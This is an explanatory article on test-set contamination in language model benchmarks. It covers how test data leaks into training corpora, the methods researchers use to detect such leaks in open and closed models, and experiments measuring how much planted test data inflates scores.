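# Machine-learning research on test-set contamination in language model benchmarks

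## What is test-set contamination, and why did researchers call for it to be measured?

Test-set contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions or answers in a language model's training data. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. In post-training, they train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs.

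Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school math problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmark makers often divide the questions into a training set for learning the task, a development set for tuning, and a test set for scoring. A test score measures how well a model handles new questions only if the test set stayed out of the model's training data. Otherwise, memorization may inflate the score.

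Most pretraining text comes from the web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, identified two ways a benchmark gets into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Either its makers built it from web text, or someone uploaded it afterwards, for instance to the code-sharing site GitHub. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, traced individual leaks and found that online quizzes and newer benchmarks also reuse old questions, and that papers and blog posts quote items as examples. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. According to the position paper *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), restricted items can still enter training data through aggregated datasets or through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

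### The case for measuring it

By 2023 most researchers worked with models that someone else had trained, and the companies behind the best ones kept their training data secret. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argued in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that this endangered evaluation throughout natural language processing (NLP). A contaminated model looks better than it is, so people prefer it to uncontaminated rivals. They worried more about damage to the scientific literature. Suppose a team reports that a new way of prompting lets a model label names in news text without any training examples. If the model had memorised the labels, the finding is false, and researchers may discard a correct competing hypothesis because of it.

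Sainz and colleagues used the example of CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news sentences in which annotators marked every person, organisation and place. Several preprints had evaluated ChatGPT on it, and a paper at a leading conference had evaluated GPT-3 and Codex, two earlier OpenAI models. When Sainz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the first instances of the dataset, it returned them word for word, tags included, starting with the sentence "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". The coding models WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot also reproduced them. This did not surprise the researchers, because people had uploaded the dataset to GitHub several times and all three models had GitHub text in their training data.

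However, the models reproduced the training split of CoNLL-2003. This makes a leak of the test split likely, because the files tend to be distributed together, but does not demonstrate one. The difference matters under the paper's scheme, which divides contamination into three kinds.

Guideline contamination occurs when the training data contain the instructions that human annotators followed. ACE05, a dataset for extracting information from text, requires a licence, but its detailed guidelines, including examples, are freely available online. Raw text contamination occurs when the model has trained on the underlying text without the labels. MultiCoNER 2, a name-recognition dataset, draws on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer uses for pretraining. Wikipedia's link markup also shows where many names begin and end. Annotation contamination occurs when the model has been exposed to the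 labels themselves.

If test labels leak, the experiment is invalid, because the model could recall the answers on which researchers score it. Leaked training labels do less damage. Every model may learn from the training split, so a comparison among models that all did so is still fair. But the leak invalidates any claim about zero-shot performance (the model gets no worked examples) or few-shot performance (it gets a handful in the prompt). For example, OpenAI deliberately put part of the GSM8K training set into GPT-4's pretraining data, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marks the model's 92.0% on GSM8K with an asterisk for that reason. Sainz and colleagues therefore refused to treat the figure as a zero-shot result when comparing it with other models.

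Test data can leak into a model at three stages. Leaks are hard to avoid in pretraining, since nobody can list in advance every dataset that researchers will later use to test a model. They are rarer in fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers, because teams usually document that data. But Sainz and colleagues saw a growing risk in fine-tuning because developers had begun to train small models on text from larger ones, which may be contaminated themselves, and crowdworkers had begun to use language models to write supposedly human data.

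The last stage at which contamination can occur is after deployment. A researcher who evaluates a commercial model sends the test items to the company that runs it, and the company has a financial reason to retrain on inputs that its model handled badly. This incentive is plausible, but the paper cites the recitations of CoNLL-2003 as evidence, and copies of the dataset on GitHub are enough to explain those.

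For open models, whose training data anyone can inspect, Sainz and colleagues recommended measuring the share of the benchmark that appears in the training corpus. For closed models, they adapted a definition from research on memorisation. A benchmark item *s* is extractable if the model produces it when prompted with the *k* items that come directly before it in the file, and the degree of contamination is the share of all items that are extractable. Later completion tests build on the same idea. A high share is strong evidence of a leak, but a low share doesn't rule one out, because a model can train on a text without becoming able to recite it. Sainz and colleagues suggested, while calling it speculation, that a model might gain no advantage from items it had not memorised.

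### Overlap search and the early disclosures

When the training corpus is available, researchers usually check for contamination with an overlap search. They split each test item into short overlapping sequences of words, called n-grams, and look for each one in the corpus. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3. OpenAI had meant to delete all overlaps between benchmarks and training data before training, but a bug left many in place, and retraining was too expensive. Its researchers instead flagged every item that shared a 13-gram with the corpus and compared the model's score on the remaining, "clean" items with its score on the full benchmark. A lower score on the clean items would suggest that contamination had inflated the full score.

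Searching for shorter word sequences catches more edited copies of test questions, but also more stock phrases. A question of 20 words contains eight 13-grams, and changing its tenth word breaks all eight, so a search for 13-grams misses the copy. The same question contains thirteen 8-grams, and five of them survive the change. *TinyGSM* (2023), which introduced a set of synthetic mathematics problems written by OpenAI's models, checked 11 million questions against the GSM8K test set. It found 22 questions with a matching 13-gram and about 38,000 with a matching 8-gram, but neither count establishes how many real leaks there were.

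The GPT-3 analysis also produced false positives. The search flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP, but in every overlap that the team inspected, the corpus contained the passage and not the question and its answer. The clean subset may also be harder or easier than the rest. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the clean items, but a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed roughly the same drop. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were easier, but said they could not prove it. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) repeated these caveats in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, when they applied the procedure to Google's FLAN model.

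Sainz and colleagues cited GPT-3's filtering bug to show that the danger was real. They also cited the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which disclosed that a contamination check had found portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, accidentally included in the training set. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

They also cited the study of C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl on which several models had trained. Dodge and colleagues searched it for whole test examples, ignoring only capitalisation and punctuation. For tasks such as summarisation, where the reference text is the answer, they found between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference texts in C4. For GLUE, a common suite of language-understanding tasks, they searched for inputs without labels and found between 1.8% and 53.6% of them. Sainz and colleagues summarised this as test splits that had entered C4 from GitHub.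 Dodge and colleagues were more cautious, noting that they saw no case in which a dataset hosted online had brought its inputs and labels into the corpus together. Most of what they found on GLUE was closer to raw text contamination.

Larger searches have since become practical. Xu, Liu and colleagues built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text and cut each test item into strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word. Their contamination score is

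η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings in the item),

and they call an item "dirty" when η is at least 80%. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered 17-terabyte web corpus, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty, as were 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark. They then had a language model sort the dirty items from all 24 benchmarks. In 82.6% of cases the question and the correct answer both appeared in the benchmark's own format, in 10.9% the answer was missing, and about 1% were false positives. These rates describe the corpus. A developer who filters it before training may end up with a cleaner model.

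All such searches detect only unbroken runs of identical text, so they miss paraphrases, as *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) pointed out. They also miss translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of their content, counted by dataset and language, was translated from English. A model trained on an English test set may therefore do better on the Hindi version, even though a search of its training data for the Hindi text would find nothing.

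### The registry

Avoiding every dataset with published test labels would have left many NLP tasks without a benchmark, so Sainz and colleagues asked the field to document leaks instead. They made four proposals:

- develop automatic or semi-automatic ways to detect exposure;
- build a registry of cases, with the evidence for each;
- encourage authors to use such tools before they publish;
- handle contamination in peer review, and flag published papers whose conclusions it undermines.

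An early registry, the LM Contamination Index, already existed and was run by the authors' own group. In 2024 CONDA, a workshop on data contamination, followed with a public database to which anyone could submit evidence. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiled the 566 entries that 23 contributors had submitted by 23 June of that year, covering 91 datasets and 42 contaminated corpora or models. It lists 144 findings of no contamination and 432 contamination events, of which 317 concerned test sets, 95 development sets and 20 training sets. (The two totals add up to 576, ten more than the number of entries.) C4 had the most test-set reports of any corpus, with 35, and GPT-3 the most of any model, with 24.

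The 317 events include cases in which test material leaked without the answers. Any finding above 0% counts as an event, and the organisers call the evidence hardly comparable. GPT-3's entries include QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP, the three benchmarks for which OpenAI had found passages but no answers. The C4 entry, which uses data from "Documenting Large Webtext Corpora", likewise lists both datasets with leaked reference texts and GLUE tasks with only leaked inputs. Many entries come from developers' own reports, so high counts also reflect developers' candour.

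Part of this record-keeping is now automatic. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public bulletin, reruns the search by Xu, Liu and colleagues on new Common Crawl releases. The share of dirty GSM8K questions was 0.7% in one 2025 crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after. A few pages containing most of the test set could cause such a jump, so a clean result for one crawl is weak evidence that another is clean.

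### How later surveys draw the line

*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) ranks contamination by severity. At the label level, the most severe, the model trains on test items with their answers. At the data level, it trains on the items alone. At the information level, it trains on facts about the benchmark, such as its metadata or the proportions of its labels. This level is the closest match to leaked guidelines. At the semantic level, the model trains on material on the same topic or from the same source. Less severe contamination is harder to detect. For example, a developer can filter out the exact solution to a coding problem, but can hardly filter out every tutorial that explains how to solve it.

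Xu, Guan and colleagues define contamination more broadly than Sainz and colleagues, and by a different criterion. For Sainz and colleagues, contamination is a breach of the experimental protocol, whatever its effect, while Xu, Guan and colleagues define it as exposure that distorts the evaluation. Xu, Guan and colleagues also have no separate level for leaked training labels, so their scheme loses the distinction between an invalid experiment and an invalid zero-shot claim.

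Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, keep the three stages from Sainz and colleagues and also classify contamination by what leaked: single items or whole datasets; text, labels or both; and original or reworded versions. *Beyond the Black Box* (January 2026), another survey, first defines contamination more narrowly, as test samples in the pretraining corpus, but later treats altered copies and leaks after pretraining as part of the problem.

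If contamination includes reworded test data and text on the same topics, it is difficult to distinguish from ordinary learning. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on several kinds of leaked and related text. Other data from the same domain often improved its performance as much as the test data did. Cheng and colleagues list the boundary between contamination and generalisation among the field's unsolved problems.

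## How can researchers tell that a model has seen a test when its training data are secret?

An overlap search requires the training corpus, which the developers of leading models rarely publish. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard that October and found that none had a disclosed training set. Outside researchers therefore have to work from a model's behaviour, using either the text it writes or the probabilities it assigns to text they supply.

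### Completion tests

Sainz and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for the first items of a dataset. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) instead drew ten random items from one split of a dataset and cut each one short. For each item, they gave the model the names of the dataset and split, the first part of the item, and its label, and told it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. They call this prompt a guided instruction.

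Golchin and Surdeanu give an example from WNLI, a dataset of paired texts labeled by whether the second follows from the first. In the first text, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and then "It waited at the top." The label is "entailment", so the second text, which GPT-4 had to supply, must follow from the first. Given the guided instruction, which names the dataset and split, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which is the sentence in the dataset. Given a general instruction with the same text and label but without those names, it wrote a longer sentence of its own about a cat at the top of a tree after a chase.

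They proposed two rules for judging a whole split from ten completions. The first rule scores the completions from both instructions against the true text, using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, or BLEURT, which measures similarity of meaning. The split counts as contaminated if the average score is significantly higher under the guided instruction. The second rule uses only the guided completions. GPT-4, given a few examples judged by people, looks for exact and near-exact matches, and one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten are enough to flag the split.

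Golchin and Surdeanu tested the rules on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using two splits from each of seven datasets, for 14 settings per model. The matching rule's results agreed with the judgments of two human experts in all 14 settings for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-3.5. The overlap rule's results, using ROUGE-L, agreed with the experts' judgments in 13 settings for GPT-4 but only 7 for GPT-3.5, no better than chance.

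The figures that the paper calls accuracy measure agreement with the experts, since nobody outside OpenAI knew what either model had trained on. The experts read the same completions and applied the same threshold of one exact or two near-exact matches. Their agreement shows that GPT-4 can replace a human reader, but not how often either is right about the training data. The GPT-3.5 figure is even weaker evidence, because the experts flagged only one of its 14 splits, the test split of the summarisation dataset XSum. The automatic rule flagged none, and labelling every split clean regardless of the completions would also have scored 13 out of 14.

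A check on a deliberately contaminated model provides better evidence. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 further on part of the training splits of three datasets that the experts had judged clean: AG News, RTE and XSum. The model then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly. However, the added training text included the dataset and split names, which the guided instruction also supplies as cues. Fu and colleagues point out that a test that relies on such cues can miss a leak if the items entered the training data without them.

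The method can also wrongly flag an item as memorised, because some endings are easy to guess. In WNLI items, the second text usually repeats part of the first with the pronoun replaced. A model that had learned this format might produce "The cat waited at the top" without having memorised the item, and naming WNLI in the prompt would make it more likely to follow the format. Familiarity with the format could therefore explain some of the better completions under the guided instruction, which Golchin and Surdeanu argue only contamination can explain.

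*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often completion tests give wrong results. Anand tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using a simpler version of the test that Wu and colleagues had applied to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The problems came from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words, without the dataset's name, and continued the text. Anand counted exact matches and, as a looser measure, completions with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75.

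The results depended heavily on how much text was left to complete. At a 60% prefix, the ROUGE-L threshold flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words remaining, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25. None of the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family was flagged on long remainders. Stock phrases shared between problems explained only about a fifth of the flags. More often, the start of the particular problem made its end predictable, for example when the last words repeated a quantity that the problem had already defined.

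Anand counted false positives on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, though three of the models may have seen some from 2025. Exact matching produced no false positives at prefixes of 40% and 60%, but flagged 8.6% of cases at 80%. On the 2026 problems alone, the rate at 80% was still 6.2%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after an 80% prefix.

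The test also seems to miss leaks. DeepSeek built two of the audited models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models, which recite much of MATH-500. The DeepSeek versions recited almost none of it beyond what other models could also complete. Anand says this is consistent with a missed leak but doesn't prove one. Anand also compared the test's flags with exposure for Olmo 3, a model with public training data, by searching its predecessor's corpus as a stand-in. The two had no clear relation. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems that appeared in that corpus's web text, and 16 of the 163 that appeared nowhere in the searched data.

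Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, showing at most 60% of the problem, and preferring exact matches. Testers should also report the false-positive rate on similar problems published after the model's training, and check whether unrelated models can complete the same items. With this last control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flag rate at a 60% prefix fell from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the rate for every model outside its family was 1.6% or lower. The test therefore detects something specific to Qwen2.5, but about half of the original flags were not good evidence of it.

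### From reciting to recognising

A model may recognise a text that it cannot recite, so a later method, described in *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023), tests recognition with multiple-choice questions. The model has to pick the exact wording from the dataset out of five options: the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options".

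Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, which would distort the score. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore begin with a quiz that contains only reworded versions, and note which positions the model rarely picks. In 100 such questions on the AG News training split, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E ("none") 71 times, and B, C and D never. When they put the original items in position B, it chose B 88 times. They try each neglected position and take the best score as the upper estimate of contamination. A correction for chance gives the lower estimate:

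κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of originals the model picked and pₑ is how often it picked that position when no original was there. Here pₑ is zero, so both estimates are 88%.

Golchin and Surdeanu tested the quiz by training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 items from MeetingBank, a dataset newer than the model. When all 100 quiz items came from this training data, the quiz estimated contamination at 86–87%. The estimate was 46–49% when half did and 0–3% when none did. The 0–3% result shows that GPT-3.5 did not prefer the originals simply because they read more naturally than the machine-made rewrites. The older completion test recovered only 1% of the items even when the model had trained on all of them. They concluded that completion can detect contamination when memorisation is strong, but cannot estimate how much of a dataset leaked.

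Their estimates for real models were far higher than those from completion. For GPT-4 on the test split of XSum, for example, the figures were 95% and 7%. The higher estimates are harder to trust because nobody could check them against the training data. The controlled models were also trained on the items in a short, targeted round, which probably leaves a stronger trace than a few appearances among trillions of tokens.

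### A statistical test based on the order of the items

Both of these methods can misclassify a good guess as memorization, and neither guarantees a limit on how often this happens. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that does guarantee such a limit, using the order of a benchmark's items instead of their content.

The test by Oren and colleagues relies on exchangeability. A dataset is exchangeable if every order of its items is equally likely, as when its makers shuffled it before publication. A model that has never trained on the dataset should then favour the published order only by chance. A model that trained on the published file may favour that order because it learned to predict each item from the text before it. Oren and colleagues measure this with log-probability, the logarithm of the probability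 that a model assigns to a text, which is higher for more probable texts.

In the basic version, they compute the log-probability of the whole test set in its published order and in *m* random orders. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never trained on the set, is

p = (number of shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose a researcher compares the published order with 99 shuffles. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than every shuffle, p = 1/100. If four shuffles get a higher probability, p = 5/100. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/100, however large the difference in probability, and a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

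Oren and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting the test set into consecutive blocks, or shards. A set of 1,000 items might become 50 shards of 20. For each shard, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions. If the model has not trained on the set, these 50 differences should average about zero, and a t-test checks whether they do. The basic test only counts how many shuffles have a lower log-probability than the published order, while the t-test also uses the size of the differences and their consistency across shards. If the average difference is as large as the standard deviation between shards, then t = √50 ≈ 7.1, and the p-value is about three in a billion, even with only a few dozen shuffles per shard. However, the guarantee becomes approximate and requires the items to be independent.

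To see how sensitive the contamination test is, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of about 1,000 items. They first shuffled each set to guarantee exchangeability, then inserted between 1 and 100 copies of it.

| Test set | Copies | Basic test, p | Sharded test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
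| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The test found no evidence of contamination when the training data contained one copy of a test set, but overwhelming evidence when they contained ten. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, it detected some test sets at two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the threshold for detection at around four.

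"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" reports an audit of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. The audit found little sign of contamination except for Mistral on the easy portion of the ARC science benchmark, where p = 0.001. But it included 31 such tests, and that many tests of clean models would produce at least one p-value this low about 3% of the time. The paper calls the result borderline and does not claim to have proved a leak.

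The exchangeability assumption fails for part of MMLU. The test flagged 14 of the benchmark's 57 subject files in GPT-2, BioMedLM or both, although neither model could have trained on them, because GPT-2 is older than MMLU and BioMedLM trained only on biomedical literature. The examples in those files must already be ordered in some pattern. Oren and colleagues excluded the files and obtained low combined p-values for Llama 2 (0.014) and Mistral (0.011), but the test's formal guarantee no longer applied.

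The proof thus holds only under demanding conditions. It needs log-probabilities, and Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, note that companies now reveal few or none for their leading models. The benchmark must also be in random order, which an outsider cannot confirm without knowing how its makers assembled it. Fu and colleagues doubt that coding and reasoning benchmarks meet this condition. Finally, the model must have trained on verbatim copies in the published order. The test can miss scattered questions, paraphrases, reshuffled copies and even a single complete copy, so a non-significant result does not show that a model is uncontaminated. For the models in their audit, Oren and colleagues inferred only that most of the test sets probably had not appeared in the training data more than two to ten times.

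### How dependable are the other detectors?

Many other methods come from research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most start from the assumption that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Researchers usually report a method's performance as an AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

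Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and found that the methods rely on eight assumptions, six of which can fail. They tested three of the assumptions by comparing texts that were in a model's training data with texts from the same sources that were not. On pretraining data, methods based on these assumptions did about as well as guessing. On fine-tuning data, the results ranged from near chance to an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset. The researchers suspect that models in pretraining mostly learn general patterns in their data rather than individual texts. When the two sets of texts came from different domains, the scores mainly reflected which domain was easier to predict, so a detector could score very well or below chance without detecting any training.

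In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed such differences more thoroughly. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and matched seen and unseen texts in wording and, where they could, in date and quality. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. The best method that needed no labelled examples was one of the oldest and simplest. It compares a text's log-probability with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Guided instruction and the quiz both scored 0.49. The task was stricter than Golchin and Surdeanu's because it required a judgement on each text instead of a whole split, but the results do not support the quiz's item-by-item estimates.

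However, benchmarks may be easier to detect than ordinary web text. On problems from GSM8K, which OLMo 3 also had in its training data, the five best methods reached AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00. The subject doesn't explain this, since forum discussions of mathematics were much harder to detect. The number of copies doesn't explain it either.

Access to a model's internals helps somewhat. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, ran a competition to identify source-code files from the training data of open models. The winning method, which also used the models' internal activations, reached an AUC of 0.77, and 0.75 on a model the contestants had not been able to study. The other methods did only slightly better than guessing. Even the winning method misses most of the training files when it is set to give almost no false positives.

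Researchers can combine weak evidence about single items across a whole benchmark, but they need a fair comparison. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three dataset-level detectors on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. One detector compares the suspect data with similar data that the model was not trained on. It falsely indicated that OLMo 2 had been trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, possibly because these differ from the test splits in style or difficulty. Another detector, CoDeC, measures whether showing the model a few other items from the same dataset improves its predictions of the next one. These items usually help when the dataset is unfamiliar, but help less or even make the predictions worse when it is memorised. CoDeC gave similar scores to the training and test splits of the same dataset,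 so it could not show which had leaked. Zarzecki and colleagues concluded that detection cannot yet replace disclosure of the training data.

Lau and colleagues adapted CoDeC's idea to models that return only text by checking whether the added items change the model's next word. Their method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95 on 11 open models. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of the separation may come from changes in text over time. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in topic alone would not explain why helpful context made predictions worse on the seen data. Post-training can weaken the signals detectors rely on without removing the gain in score, although they found that their signal largely survived ordinary post-training.

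A detector that finds nothing may also have had too few items to work with. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection, at a false-positive rate of 5%, as

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²,

where α is the share of the benchmark that leaked and *e* is the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5 and the whole benchmark leaked, 25 items are enough. If a tenth of it leaked, the auditor needs almost 2,500, and the GSM8K test set has only 1,319. The formula is a rough guide, and it proved unreliable in the authors' own trials when it called for small samples. They recommend that auditors report how large a leak their test could have caught whenever they report that they found none.

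## How much does a known amount of leaked test data raise a score, and can the score be corrected?

Detection can at best show that a model has seen a test. How much the leak raised the score depends on what the same model would have scored without it. Comparing leaked with clean items in a finished model can't isolate the leak's effect, because the leaked items may already have been easier, as OpenAI suspected of PIQA. Researchers therefore leak test items on purpose, choosing at random which items to plant in the training data and how many copies to add. Random selection makes the planted and held-out items equally hard on average, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the leak raised the score.

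### Multiple-choice questions

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. They kept 10,000 of these out of the training text and inserted the rest at random places in it, with 4 to 144 copies of each question and its correct answer. To get an inserted question right, a model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

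The benchmarks contained many near-duplicates, so a planted question could have revealed the answer to a held-out one. Bordt and colleagues removed the near-duplicates and then checked whether planted questions still affected scores on held-out ones. A heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on the held-out questions and a clean one scored 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

They first used compute-optimal training, which means about 20 tokens per parameter (the "Chinchilla" ratio). The accuracies, in percent, were:

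| Parameters | Held-out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added almost 16 points to the 774-million-parameter model's score, although one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of its training data. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. They did not measure this in the main experiment because single copies had often changed the score by only one or two points in preliminary runs, too little to distinguish from chance.

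Most developers now overtrain their models, meaning they train on far more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. Overtraining shrinks the effect of leaked test data. Twelve copies of the test data gave the 124-million-parameter model an 18-point advantage when it was trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of data, but no detectable advantage at 15 times the compute-optimal amount.

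To test whether forgetting was the cause, Bordt and colleagues planted all the copies in a short stretch early in training, then continued training on fresh text. The advantage peaked right after the leak and then declined. After further training on five times the compute-optimal amount, it had disappeared even for questions with 144 copies. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

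Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that makes the training algorithm shrink every parameter slightly at each step. An adjustment made at step t₁ survives to step t₂ only in the proportion

w = (1 − γλ) multiplied over all the steps in between,

where γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. In the experiments, models forgot planted questions faster than *w* fell. Bordt and colleagues therefore used *w* as a cautious estimate for models too large to retrain. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. The estimate leaves open what happens to a leak in the other 90%.

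They also ran a direct test on a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four whole benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained version raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer showed significant inflation, while HellaSwag and PIQA were still inflated by about 2 points.

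A model forgets leaked test data less readily when the leak continues throughout training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread the copies evenly over the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about seven times the compute-optimal amount of data. Four copies raised the score by about 1 point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19.

### Written solutions

Many newer benchmarks require the model to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination of this kind of benchmark in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size, from 34 to 344 million parameters, and number of copies of the test set in the training data, from 0 to 3,162. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was mathematically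 equivalent to the reference answer.

With up to ten copies of the test problems in their training data, the models scored close to the uncontaminated ones, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. The models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, even models trained on 316 copies scored no more than 0.04%.

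The same experiments led to a more surprising claim about loss, which is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the MATH solutions:

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ and α describe how quickly more of it helps. *E* is the "irreducible" loss, the level that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. It was 3.594 for clean training data and 0.0347 with 316 copies of the test set. With a single copy, almost all the models already had a loss below 3.594. On the fitted curve, one copy was therefore worth more than unlimited computation on clean data.

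This claim depends on extending a curve from five small models to infinity. The figure of 3.594 also applies only to their mix of web text, so a clean corpus with more mathematics could well give a lower value.

A lower loss need not mean more correct answers. A model can lower its loss by learning the notation and phrasing of MATH solutions, and partial memorisation helps little when the whole solution has to be right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90%, and samples its tokens from these probabilities, will reproduce a 100-token solution about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Small improvements per token can therefore raise the score suddenly.

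Sampling temperature matters for the same reason. At temperature 0, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for their main results, the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1 it samples from its probabilities, so it can depart from a memorised solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered scores most on long solutions. It roughly halved the scores of models trained on at most ten copies of the test set, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

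Overtraining reduced the effect of the leak here too. As the training data increased to as much as 16 times the compute-optimal amount, loss on MATH fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones.

### Do these results conflict?

Some experiments show large effects from small leaks, while Bordt and colleagues found almost no effect in overtrained models. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain the difference by a model's capacity and incentive to memorise. Capacity grows with the number of parameters, and incentive is how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss. They measure the "dose" of a leak by the test set's share of all training tokens, rather than by the number of copies. If the corpus is ten times as large, four copies make up a tenth of the dose, so on this account overtraining should reduce the effect.

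Models of similar size can gain very different amounts from leaked test data, and a larger dose does not always produce a larger gain. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model gained 11 points from four copies of the test data, which made up at most about 0.03% of its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues' 344-million-parameter model gained very little from ten copies of MATH, about 0.2% of its training data. The most likely reason is the type of answer. A slight change in probability can decide a multiple-choice question, but a written solution requires the model to stay correct from start to finish.

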